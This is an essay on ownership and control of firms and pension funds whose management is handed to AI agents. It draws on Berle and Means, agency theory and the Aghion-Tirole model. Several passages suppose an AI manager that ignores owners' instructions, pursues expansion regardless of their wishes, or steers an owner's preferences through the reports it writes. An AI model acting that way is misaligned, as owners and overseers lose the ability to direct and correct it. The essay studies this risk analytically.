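# Ownership and control of firms and funds run by AI agents

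## Owners, directors, managers and AI agents

Most large companies belong to shareholders who do not run them. A board of directors oversees the business, and hired executives make the daily decisions. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human involvement. They can now do some of the executives' work, and developers have put a few in charge of small businesses. If agents come to do most of that work, people may own companies that no person manages. It is unclear whether those owners would still decide what their companies do.

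The California State Teachers' Retirement System (CalSTRS) pays pensions to retired teachers. It managed $369.6 billion in July 2025 and had more than a million members and beneficiaries, according to a news release by Jones-Ferguson, *CalSTRS protects portfolio, members' pensions by diligently voting on company directors* (2025). Members who retired in the 2023–24 fiscal year receive an average of $5,659 a month. Suppose the fund holds shares in a manufacturer where an AI agent chooses suppliers, sets prices and decides which new plants to build. The agent could try to pay shareholders as much as possible or to make the company as large as possible. These aims conflict when the company has spare cash, which it can either pay out or spend on growth. Who decides which aim the agent should pursue?

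### What a share gives its holder

A share is one of many equal parts of a company. It carries a residual claim, which is the right to whatever income is left after the company has paid everyone else it owes. If a company takes in $100 million in a year and owes $92 million to its workers, suppliers, lenders and the tax office, $8 million remains, and a holder of one percent of the shares has a claim on $80,000 of it. If costs rise by $4 million, that claim halves, while the lenders receive the same amount as before. Good and bad management therefore affect shareholders more than anyone else with a claim on the company, which is the usual argument for giving them the vote.

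Shareholders have a claim on the company's value, but they may wait a long time for cash. In the United States the board normally decides whether to pay a dividend, so a profitable company can keep its earnings for years and spend them on new plants. The shareholders gain from this only if the plants turn out to be worth what they cost.

Shareholders can also leave by selling their shares. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines a corporation partly by the fact that its owners can generally sell their residual claims without the permission of anyone else who has a contract with the firm. A sale does not in itself change what the company does, since the buyer gets the same claim on a business under the same managers.

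Shareholders vote on a short list of matters. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, sets out the usual ones in its *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, revised 2023). It says shareholders should be able to elect and remove directors, approve the outside auditor, and have a say on changes to the company's founding documents, on issuing new shares, and on deals so large that they amount to selling the company. They should also receive regular information about the business.

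Nothing on the list lets a shareholder direct the business. The OECD's practical reasons are that shareholders differ in their interests, horizons and abilities, and that a company has to make decisions faster than its owners could vote on them. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs companies incorporated in that state, the board manages the business or directs those who do. Delaware is a leading place to incorporate, and its courts treat this rule as fundamental, according to the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), which cites the 1984 case *Aronson v. Lewis*. Every other American state has an equivalent rule, according to a law-school text on Open Casebook.

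Shareholders can put proposals to a company's annual meeting, but these are usually recommendations to the board. CalSTRS voted on 1,212 of them in the 2025 season and opposed 728. Jones-Ferguson says the fund opposed some because they were too prescriptive, and that it prefers companies to work out their own strategies. So the fund cannot order the manufacturer to change a supplier or cut a price, and it might well not want to.

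### The chain of delegation

The fund holds the manufacturer's shares for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits, and the teacher owns none of them. The teacher has a claim to a pension, which the fund must pay in full whether or not a particular holding does well. CalSTRS's *Investment Policy Statement* (2024) records that California's constitution gives the fund's board sole responsibility for the assets. Board members have a fiduciary duty, meaning that they must act solely in the interest of the people they serve. The teacher therefore has no direct say in whether the fund holds the manufacturer's shares or in how the manufacturer does business.

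The fund's board, sitting as an investment committee, sets broad policy: the fund's objectives, its tolerance for risk and the share of money that goes into each broad kind of asset, according to CalSTRS's *Teachers' Retirement Board Investment Committee Charter* (2026). In January 2024 the board adopted a long-term target of 38 percent in publicly traded shares, plus or minus eight percentage points. It also decides how the fund will select a chief investment officer and reviews that officer's performance every year.

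The board may delegate any of its powers to the fund's chief executive, who has passed the authority to buy and sell investments to the chief investment officer. The limits on this authority include a cap on daily trades of a tenth of each public-market portfolio and a cap of $1.5 billion on cash going out to private investments. The investment officer delegates to staff, who choose and oversee the people who run individual portfolios, some inside the fund and some at outside firms. Under CalSTRS's *Global Equity Investment Policy* (2024), the fund's own staff may run only portfolios based on an index, which is a published list of shares, and may stray from it only slightly. The manufacturer was on such a list, so it is quite possible that nobody at the fund picked it.

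Staff also cast more than 100,000 votes a year at about 10,000 company meetings. CalSTRS's *Proxy voting* page describes directors as working on behalf of shareholders and calls the ability to change them fundamental. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director without giving a reason.

The next link, the manufacturer's own board, approves long-term plans and hires and fires the senior executives, who run the company day to day and delegate most decisions to their staff. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts will not second-guess a board decision that later proves unwise, as long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted with due care and in good faith. Directors have wide discretion over how the company seeks profit, but they owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders and must consider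 which lawful and ethical course would serve the stockholders best.

Formally, the manufacturer's board decides what the company is for, and it must do so with the shareholders in mind. Jensen and Meckling would object to how the question is put, because they see a firm as a legal fiction that connects many people's contracts and has no more purpose of its own than the wheat market has. Its apparent purpose is the outcome of a contest between managers, investors, workers, lenders and customers, whose aims conflict. In these terms, I think the opening question becomes whose aims prevail in that contest, and how far the shareholders' aims do.

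An AI agent cannot sit on that board, because Delaware requires directors to be natural persons. The agent in the example is one or two levels below the board and does the work of executives and their purchasing, pricing and planning staff. The chain from the teacher to the agent runs through the fund's board, chief executive, investment officer and portfolio staff, then the manufacturer's board and whichever executives remain.

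### Principals and agents

Economists use the same two terms for every link in this chain. The principal is the person for whom work is done, and the agent is whoever does it, human or AI. In Jensen and Meckling's definition, which was written for human parties, the principal engages the agent under a contract and hands over some authority to make decisions. They regarded the relationship between stockholders and managers as a pure case of agency. Most parties in the chain play both roles. The fund's chief executive, for example, is the board's agent and the investment officer's principal.

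Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than economists do. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law from 2006, does not count directors as the shareholders' agents in the strict sense. It also classes computer programs, "at present", as instruments of the people who use them rather than as agents. The economic sense is the relevant one here because it covers anyone or anything that makes decisions for somebody else.

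Principals hand over decisions because fixed orders work badly. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a set price. If the market price falls, the company overpays. An order to buy at the lowest price is better, but the cheapest supplier may deliver poor materials or be in trouble with its workers or regulators. Because no list of such exceptions is ever complete, the owner lets the manager use judgment.

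The same discretion puts the principal at risk. An employer knows less about a job candidate's abilities than the candidate does, and may find it hard to tell afterwards whether the work was done well. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own, a passage that Jensen and Meckling quote at the start of their paper. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means reported that the owners of many of the largest American companies no longer controlled them.

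### How an AI agent manages a business

Kolt defines AI agents as systems technically able to plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. They differ from AI that produces text or a forecast and then stops. Singh (2026), in *Development of AI Governance Principles*, a presentation to the CalSTRS board, illustrated the difference with an example from the fund's work. A generative system drafts a letter to a teacher, which a staff member checks and sends. An agentic system identifies the teacher's missing records, searches the database, writes to the former employer and assembles the file.

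AI agents vary in how independently they act. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-step scale on which AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and finally a fully autonomous agent. Most systems that people call AI agents are not fully autonomous. To be included in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of systems already in use, an agent must be able to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, which is less demanding than full autonomy.

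Developers build a typical agent around a language model, adding ways to plan, store information and use other software. To put one in charge of the manufacturer's purchasing, an executive would give it spending limits and a goal, such as keeping the plants supplied at the lowest cost for a given quality. The executive would also connect it to the order book, the stock records, an email account and a means of payment. The agent breaks the goal into tasks. It checks what is running low, asks suppliers for quotes, compares them with past prices, places an order and pays. It then records what it did, looks at the result and chooses the next step. It may pass some tasks to other AI agents. The company can require human approval for certain steps. The developers of AutoGPT, an early agent, did this, though they meant to relax the requirement over time.

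An AI manager is an agent of this kind that runs the daily business of a whole firm or fund. Unlike older software that reorders bolts whenever the bin is half empty, it has to fill gaps in its instructions. Kolt discusses a test that the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what to sell, which customers to pursue and how to advertise to them, and these choices determine most of what the business is.

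CalSTRS has begun to ask about this kind of delegation in its own offices. In July 2026, Singh put four questions to the board, including what authority people are handing to AI and who remains accountable. The draft principles under discussion would keep human judgment primary in decisions with material consequences for investments. They cover the fund's own use of AI, not its use by the companies whose shares the fund holds.

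### Two expectations

Owners could lose control of a firm while still holding its shares. An AI manager could make more decisions in a day than a board could review in a year, for reasons that no director can follow. The directors and fund staff who ought to notice a problem may be relying on AI agents themselves. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that people who cannot interfere with a fast machine once it has started had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. But goals that are easy to measure, such as sales or profit, tend to displace those that are not. An AI manager that has learned to pursue expansion might spend all the firm's spare money on it, and shareholders might change little by electing new directors. Fagan describes an extreme case, an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them out and collects payment,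 and would keep doing so even if every record of its owner disappeared.

The opposite expectation is that owners of AI-run firms will be richer and better served than owners are today. An AI manager needs no salary or private jet and has no career to protect. It could work around the clock and keep a record of every decision that owners could inspect. If it ran the business more cheaply or more skilfully, the gain would go to the owners, as holders of the residual claim. Owners might also need to delegate less discretion. Fagan argues that where the right decision can be computed, owners can have a machine apply their own rules continuously, and the human manager comes to resemble a trustee who looks after property. He does not expect this to cover everything a company does, since some changes are impossible to foresee. Where it did apply, a pension fund could state what it wanted from a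 company and get closer to that than it now does with hired executives, and the teacher's pension would be backed by more money.

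## What effective control means, and how it differs from ownership

A pension fund can hold a manufacturer's shares even if everyone at the company ignores it. To test whether the shareholders also have control, suppose they were content for the company to spend its spare cash on new plants but, after careful thought, now want dividends instead. If the company would change course without more effort or expense than they could bear, they have effective control over that matter. If it would carry on building, they are nominal owners, who hold legal title but whose wishes no longer affect how the company uses its assets.

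The test is what the company would do if its owners' wishes changed, even if they never do, because present conduct cannot settle the question. A company that builds plants because its owners want them looks the same from outside as one that would build them anyway. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, draws a similar distinction while defending the economist Amartya Sen's account of freedom. On this account, a person's preference between two options is decisive only if they would get whichever one they preferred, and would get it because they preferred it. They need not make the choice themselves, as in Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose known wish to avoid a treatment guides the doctors. Pettit also describes "virtual" control, in which a person leaves an arrangement alone while it suits them but would revise it if it stopped suiting them. Shareholders who control a company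 probably do so mostly in this way.

Only the owners' considered wishes count, meaning those they would hold with accurate information and time to reflect. A cost is bearable if it is less than the change is worth to them. Shareholders who would have to spend $50 million on a campaign to gain $10 million do not control that decision, but they might control one worth $500 million. Owners can therefore have effective control over a firm's large decisions but not its small ones.

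### Residual rights of control

Economists have often defined ownership so that it includes control. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define ownership of an asset as residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide everything about the asset that no contract has given away. For example, if a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer and the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press has the right to decide whether a second run happens. Grossman and Hart state that they do not distinguish ownership from control. In their view, shareholders as a group have control and delegate it to the board.

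Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as a single right, the right to exclude people from the asset. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the machines and everyone else, whereas a customer who dislikes that worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. The right to exclude also affects people who never receive an order. In their example, a chef on a yacht could spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must share the 240 with the skipper and the tycoon, expects 80 and does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, the chef shares with the tycoon alone, expects 120 and learns it.

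Both papers are about who should hold these rights, and assume that the holder can use them. In an AI-run firm, people could keep the rights but no longer know enough to use them. An AI manager might also lack the chef's motive, since it may have no interest in its future access to the firm.

### Five powers

An owner's control depends on five powers: to know what the firm is doing, to understand why, to instruct the manager, to dismiss the manager, and to withdraw the assets.

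An AI manager's record of its decisions is useful only if the owner has time to read it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, leaves open how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee closely. Even an owner who reads the record may not understand it. She may see that the agent dropped a supplier but not know whether the reason was price, quality or a plan to expand, so she does not know what instruction to give instead.

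*Behavioural feasible set* (Park 2026) provides some experimental evidence on the power to instruct. Park gave AI models 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must advise whether to continue production or halt it to find the source. With neutral wording, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the more cautious or ethical option every time. Park then added a sentence about pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competition. The majority recommendation changed in 15 of 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure for GPT-5 mini (25 percent) and in one of 60 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.7 percent). Neither model's majority recommendation changed in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

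The developers' training seems to be the cause. A small Llama model changed its recommendation in 67 percent of eligible cases before that training and in 9 percent afterwards. When asked to rank five groups by priority, the version without that training put shareholders first 69 percent of the time, and the training reversed its ranking. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for this situation, in which a company delegates to an AI system whose limits were set by the vendor and cannot be changed by the company.

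The models were small, and the added sentences described circumstances. Nobody told the models that the owner had decided to keep the factory running, so the results do not show that an AI manager would refuse an order. Many owners would also want a manager that does not take risks with contaminated food when profits fall. But an owner who wanted the manager to rank interests differently might not be able to achieve that with better instructions.

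Owners can dismiss the agents running a firm, or withdraw their money, without understanding much. The rich child in the economist Robin Hanson's example, who hires clever agents, might still be able to dismiss them. Dismissal changes the firm's conduct only if the replacement would behave differently. Withdrawal protects the owner's money, but a sale alone does not change what the firm does.

### Formal and real authority

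*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its model has a principal and an agent, here an owner and a manager, and several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. For each of them, at least one project would be very bad, so anyone who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random.

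The owner's best project would earn her B. She learns what every project would pay with probability E, and the manager does so with probability e. If she knows, she picks her best project, whatever the manager proposes. If only the manager knows, it proposes its own favourite, and she approves because on average this beats doing nothing. In the simplest version, that favourite is also her best project with probability a, the congruence between them, and otherwise earns her nothing. If neither knows, they do nothing. Her expected benefit, before subtracting what it costs her to investigate, is therefore

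B[E + (1 − E)ea],

and the manager settles a share (1 − E)e of decisions. The inputs below are illustrations, not estimates from any firm.

| | Informed owner | Uninformed owner | Uninformed owner, closer aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner knows (E) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Manager knows (e) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Congruence (a) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Owner settles | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Manager settles | 36% | 94% | 94% |
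| Owner's benefit | 0.89B | 0.80B | 0.94B |

In the first column, the owner investigates most decisions herself. Suppose she then hires an AI manager that knows nearly everything about the business, while she can follow only one decision in twenty. If congruence stays the same, her benefit falls from 0.89B to 0.80B. If the AI manager's aims are closer to hers, her benefit rises to 0.94B, although she still settles only one decision in twenty. She is better off after the change whenever congruence is above about 0.89. An owner's benefit can therefore rise while her control falls, so an owner who judged her control by her returns could be badly wrong.

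The owner may also have good reasons to give up control. In the model, raising her own chance of being informed is worth (1 − ea)B per unit of probability. This is 0.28B in the first column and 0.06B in the last, so she has less reason to investigate when the manager is better and more congruent. Aghion and Tirole also find that an owner investigates each decision less when decisions are urgent or when she has many subordinates. An AI manager that made many decisions quickly would probably have a similar effect. In their model, investigating less also benefits the owner by encouraging the manager, who makes less effort to find good projects when he expects her to overrule him. An AI manager probably would not need this encouragement.

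An uninformed owner can still make some use of her formal authority. In a variant that Aghion and Tirole describe, one of the projects would lose her money, and the manager can prove which one. She can refuse to approve any proposal until the manager shows that it is not the losing project. This lets her rule out the worst project, although she still doesn't choose which one goes ahead.

The share of decisions that the manager settles does not by itself show whether the owner has effective control. Suppose two owners in the last column cannot replace their managers. One manager takes its aims from its owner, and the other happens to share its owner's aims. Both managers settle 94 percent of decisions, and both owners receive 0.94B. If the owners change their aims, the first manager follows and congruence stays at 0.95. The second manager does not follow, and if congruence falls to 0.2, its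 owner's benefit falls to 0.24B. Only the first owner had effective control, because her manager's aims depended on hers.

### Hard cases

Someone who saves through an index fund, which holds every share in a published list, can sell her stake whenever she likes. She therefore controls where her money is but has almost no control over the companies. The fund's manager normally casts the votes, and selling her stake does not change the companies. Her position is much like that of Hart and Moore's customer. The manager's incentives affect how well it votes, but even a diligent manager would not change its votes because one saver changed her mind.

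A politician who puts her shares in a blind trust chooses to give up control over individual holdings. She no longer knows what she owns and cannot tell the trustee what to buy. If she can end the trust when she leaves office, she still controls the arrangement as a whole. The same would be true of someone who handed a firm to an AI manager for a fixed term, if she could still run the firm, or find someone who could, when the term ended.

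Some owners might be able to shut a firm down but not steer it. This resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can intervene afterwards at a high cost, as in the impeachment of a president. If closing an AI-run firm and starting again would cost its owner $30 million, she would put up with any conduct that cost her less than that. Her power to close the firm protects her only from larger losses, unless the manager wants to keep the firm open and behaves better because she might close it.

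Control is harder to judge when the manager has shaped the owner's wishes. Suppose an AI manager writes every report the owner reads, and after some years she wants exactly the expansion it has been planning. Pettit argues that a prisoner does not become free by coming to prefer prison, since he would still be there if he preferred to leave. By the same reasoning, the owner has no control if the firm would expand regardless of what she wanted. But the manager might follow any wish she had, while making sure that she never wanted dividends. The test therefore has to use her considered wishes. Nobody can observe what she would have wanted after reading better reports, so in practice one would have to check whether she has information sources the manager does not control.

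Finally, an AI manager might do exactly what the owner wants and adjust whenever her wishes change. On a simple reading of the test, she has full control. Pettit would disagree if this depended on the manager's goodwill, because someone with a kindly master gets their way only until the master's mood changes. This condition is Pettit's addition to Sen's account. One could reply that all control depends on something continuing to work, since a driver controls a car even though the brakes might fail. The comparison is fair if somebody other than the manager can check whether it still obeys and fix it if it doesn't, but not if the manager could stop obeying at any time and nobody could replace it. It seems best to say that the owner has effective control only if she could make the firm follow her wishes again after the manager stopped being willing to.

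### Theft, lost income and willing delegation

If a manager steals company money and the owner finds out, sues and hires somebody else, she may have lost money but kept control. She could lose control to an AI manager that takes nothing for itself and keeps perfect accounts but ignores her instructions.

Control is also separate from income. Hart and Moore distinguish the right to decide how an asset is used from the right to its profits, and point out that a firm can buy a share of another's profits by contract without gaining control. In a bad year an owner with complete control may earn nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay replying to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people who own capital would keep receiving income from it after AI had replaced human labour. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in what they call relative disempowerment, where people remain wealthy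 in absolute terms but have less and less say in economic decisions. The disagreement is largely about whether wealth would let people direct what AI systems do. The essay argues that it would if the systems gave truthful advice and were aligned, meaning roughly that they pursued what people want.

People can delegate without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate to AI may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An owner with these powers can have control without ever using them. But the powers might decay. An owner who has not chosen a manager for twenty years may no longer know how to judge one, and she could lose control without ever deciding to give it up.

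### Whether control matters when the benefit is high

The most obvious reason to want control is that congruence can fall. The owner who receives 0.94B depends on a congruence of 0.95, which she may be unable to measure and which could change when the vendor updates the system or her own circumstances change. Control insures her against such a fall, and she should pay no more for it than that protection is worth to her.

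Some people also value making decisions for its own sake. Standard consumer theory counts a shopper as no worse off if she loses every option except the one she would have picked, and Sen (1987) questions whether this is reasonable in *Freedom of Choice*. The formal model in *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) makes a person's welfare depend on the rights they hold as well as the goods they consume. The agency cost of an AI delegate comes from the gap between its objective and that broader welfare, so a delegate that pursued only its owner's income could still serve her badly.

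Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of their subjects valued decision rights beyond any practical benefit. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that compared power, independence from others and self-reliance as motives. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. This makes it doubtful that the 2014 finding extends to shareholders in large companies, who already rely on directors and executives. A founder who runs her own firm would lose more self-reliance by handing the firm to an AI manager.

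People may also be wrong to prize control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes people as often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Handing decisions over might even increase people's effective control of their situation. If an owner mainly wants a secure retirement and an AI manager provides it more reliably, she arguably has more influence over what she cares about. This argument depends on the AI being aligned, and an owner who could not check that would need some other reason to believe it.

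The board of a pension fund has less freedom than a private owner to spend money on control. Because of their fiduciary duty, its members could not do so just because they enjoyed having control. They would have to show that it protected pensions. A retired teacher who is owed the same pension either way might reasonably not mind who makes the company's decisions, as long as the fund can pay.

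## Berle and Means on the separation of ownership and control

Owners of large companies have faced a version of this problem for about a century. By the late 1920s, many big American companies had so many small shareholders that none of them could choose the directors, and the executives largely chose them instead. Berle and Means (1932) argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that these shareholders had given up much of what people normally mean by ownership. Their book is the best-known precedent for the worry that owners will lose control to AI managers, and what later happened to those shareholders is some evidence of what might follow.

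### Who chose the directors

The book's statistics came from Means, who had published them in more detail a year earlier. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) listed the 200 largest American non-financial companies at the end of 1929. These 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies held about 48 percent of the assets of all non-financial corporations. For each company, he asked who had the actual power to select all or most of the board of directors. He called this power control and divided it into five kinds.

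| Kind of control | Means's rough test | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete ownership | A small group owns 80% or more | 6% | 4% |
| Majority control | A small group owns 50–80% | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | A small investment carries most of the votes | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | A holder with roughly 20–50% dominates | 23% | 14% |
| Management control | No dominant holder known to have over 5% | 44% | 58% |

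The remaining one percent of companies were in receivership. Where the largest shareholder owned between 5 and 20 percent of the stock, Means usually treated control as shared between that shareholder and the managers.

Henry Ford's family owned all of the Ford Motor Company, so ownership and control coincided. The Van Sweringen brothers used a legal device, a chain of companies in which each held a controlling stake in the next. They held most of the shares in the first company, and with less than $20 million they controlled eight major railroads with more than $2 billion of assets. The Pennsylvania Railroad was the clearest case of management control. Its largest shareholder held 0.34 percent of the shares, and its twenty largest together held 2.7 percent.

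Managers kept control of such a company through the proxy, a form by which a shareholder lets somebody else cast their vote. A small shareholder's vote would change nothing, so in practice they either ignored the election or signed the managers' form. The form gave their vote to a committee that the managers had picked, which then elected the directors. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals who choose the next pope.

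The figures are less precise than they look. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For others he relied on newspaper reports or general belief on Wall Street, and he described many of his percentages as based on "careful guesses". He also traced control through chains of companies. If a management-controlled railroad held the dominant minority stake in a second railroad, he counted the second as management-controlled too, although it had a large shareholder. The information was best for railroads, where the separation was also most advanced. People without an important share of the ownership controlled 80 percent of the railroads. Better data would probably have changed the totals but still shown the separation.

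A more serious limit is that managers can choose the directors without having effective control. They may still do what shareholders want because they fear a revolt, and revolts did happen. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman to resign. The chairman refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the other shareholders at considerable expense and won with 65 percent of the votes cast. Shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain removed managers whom critics accused of trying to turn customers into vegetarians. But Rockefeller belonged to one of the richest families in America, and the Childs revolt came only after serious mismanagement. At a company like the Pennsylvania Railroad, shareholders probably had effective control over little besides gross failures.

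### Active and passive property

A farmer who owns a field has active property, since he decides what to plant and keeps the crop. The holder of a few railroad shares has passive property, which is a claim to income and the hope that others will run the business well. Berle and Means thought investors had exchanged active property for passive, and might now be "merely recipient of the wages of capital". They compared the investor with an independent craftsman who takes a factory job and gives up control of his own work.

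The exchange matters because a standard defence of private property is that owners, who keep the profits, will put their property to good use. In a chapter titled *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, Berle and Means asked why people who do not keep the profits would put the property to good use. Shareholders want the highest profit that a reasonable level of risk allows, as large a payout as the business can afford, and a fair market in which to sell. Someone in control who wants money can often make more by taking it from the company than by earning profits for it. Suppose he owns 60 percent of the shares and makes $1 million by selling the company property at an inflated price. His shares lose $600,000, leaving him $400,000 ahead. If he owned one percent, he would be $990,000 ahead.

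Most of Berle and Means's case depends on this kind of self-dealing. They gave other motives only a few lines. Controllers might reinvest profits to increase their own power, or pay higher wages than the business needed. They might also want a reputation for success, in which case their interests could match the shareholders', since people measured success by profit. An AI manager with no bank account has no obvious use for the $400,000, so the main argument from 1932 applies poorly to it, though the brief remark about reinvestment applies much better.

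Berle and Means believed that the law was the only safeguard shareholders could enforce. It held managers to duties of care and loyalty, but it had large gaps. For example, if a director learned that the company had struck oil and bought shares from a shareholder who didn't know, he could usually keep the profit. Most courts that had considered such cases held that he owed loyalty to the corporation, not to individual shareholders.

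Berle and Means accepted strict enforcement of shareholders' rights for a time, as protection against plunder. In the longer run, they thought the community's claims should come before those of both owners and managers. They hoped the people in control would become a "purely neutral technocracy" that divided a company's income among various groups according to public policy. Someone who accepts this reasoning could conclude that shareholders in AI-run firms deserve less of the income because they decide nothing. If governments acted on that view, a pension fund would lose money as well as control, even if the AI manager were loyal.

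### How scattered shareholders really were

Later counts of the largest American companies mostly supported Means. *The Ownership Income of Management* reports a recount by the economist Robert Larner, who concluded that only about thirty of the 200 largest non-financial corporations were still truly owner-controlled. Ownership also tends to separate from control as companies age. Helwege, Pirinsky and Stulz, in *Why Do Firms Become Widely Held?*, followed American companies that went public between 1970 and 2001. Ten years later, insiders held less than 20 percent of the shares in a majority of them. The companies whose insiders sold most had high valuations, good recent share performance and active markets in their shares. Outside investors were apparently willing to accept little control in companies that seemed to be doing well.

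Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, found a more mixed picture in a wider sample of 511 large American companies, using directories published in 1980 and 1981. On average the five largest shareholders held 24.8 percent of a company's shares, but the figure ranged from 1.3 percent to 87.1 percent. Demsetz and Lehn credited shares to whoever had the power to buy and sell them, which could be an institution investing other people's money. Five institutions with 5 percent each may have no plan to act together, so the average does not mean that shareholders were in charge.

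The economist Clifford Holderness went further in a 2009 paper and called diffuse ownership in the United States a myth, since large shareholders are common in its public companies. Cheffins and Bank replied to Holderness and other critics in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2009), which surveys the historical literature. They accept that the American pattern was never uniform, but conclude that the separation of ownership and control is still an appropriate starting point. The two positions are closer than they sound, because managers can still control a company that has a large shareholder. Rockefeller, for example, was a very large shareholder, yet the outcome of his fight with the chairman was uncertain for weeks.

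Berle and Means's 1932 picture fits much less well outside the United States. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, traced the ultimate controlling shareholders of large companies in 27 wealthy economies. Relatively few companies had scattered owners, except in economies with very good legal protection for shareholders. Families or the state usually controlled the rest, often with power far out of proportion to their share of the profits. La Porta and colleagues infer that the main problem worldwide is stopping controlling shareholders from taking money that belongs to small shareholders, rather than restraining empire-building managers.

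Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, attribute the pattern to how well the law protects investors. Where courts protect small investors badly, insiders steal from them, so few people will buy a small stake and ownership stays concentrated. The American experience is therefore limited as evidence about AI, because American owners gave up control under unusually strong legal protection, and owners with weaker protection often had no chance to do so.

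### Whether management control cost shareholders money

If managers served themselves at shareholders' expense, management-controlled companies should have earned less or paid their executives more. Berle and Means did not test this, but half a century later Stigler and Friedland (1983) did in *The Literature of Economics*, using figures from the period. They found no convincing evidence of either effect. Demsetz and Lehn, using their own data, found no significant link between ownership concentration and accounting profits.

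Demsetz and Lehn explained why companies with scattered ownership might be as profitable as others. Scattered ownership has a drawback, since a holder of one percent gets only one percent of the benefit of watching the managers and will neglect the job. It also has advantages, above all in very large companies, where a controlling stake would tie up too much of one family's wealth. If investors weigh the drawback against the advantages, each company ends up with roughly the ownership that suits it, and a comparison across companies shows no difference in profit. The pattern of ownership was consistent with this explanation. It varied with company size, how unstable profits were, and whether the company was a regulated utility or a financial institution. It also varied with whether the company was in sport or the media, where an owner may accept lower profits for the pleasure of winning or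 influencing opinion.

They expected unstable businesses to have more concentrated ownership because it is harder to tell whether their poor results come from bad management or bad luck. The same reasoning suggests that if AI managers make companies harder to judge, some investors will buy larger stakes and watch more closely. That would help correct the problem, provided that investors could still learn something by watching.

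Other evidence casts doubt on this simple account. *Ownership and Board Structures in Publicly Traded Corporations* (1998) covers 583 firms over ten years and reports that many had large changes in ownership in any given year. These changes were strongly related to top executives' departures, past share prices and takeover threats, but only weakly to the features that should determine a firm's best ownership structure. A straight-line comparison can also miss a curved relationship. Ma and Shleifer describe work from 1988 in which companies' market value, relative to their assets, rose with managers' shareholdings over much of the range, then appeared to fall when those holdings were very large. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) object that this work ignored the possibility that performance also affects ownership. Together, the studies give little support to the idea that scattered ownership was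 ruinous, but they cannot rule out a moderate loss shared by companies of every kind.

### What the shareholders got

Ma and Shleifer write that investors have usually got back the money they entrusted to corporate managers, "often with a handsome return". So for generations, owners who lost day-to-day control generally kept their income.

Good returns are weaker evidence of good management than they seem, because buyers can pay less for a badly run company. Suppose a company could earn $10 a share every year, its managers waste $3 of it, and investors want a return of 7 percent. Investors will pay $100 for a share instead of about $143, and will then earn their 7 percent as long as the waste stays at $3. The loss fell on whoever held the shares when investors first came to expect the waste. A century of decent returns therefore suggests that managers did not turn out much worse than buyers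 expected. If AI managers turned out worse than expected, the loss would fall on existing shareholders, including pension funds that bought at prices based on human management.

Owners can also earn good returns with little control, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Whether the precedent carries over to AI depends on what kept managers' aims close to those of shareholders, or limited the damage when those aims diverged.

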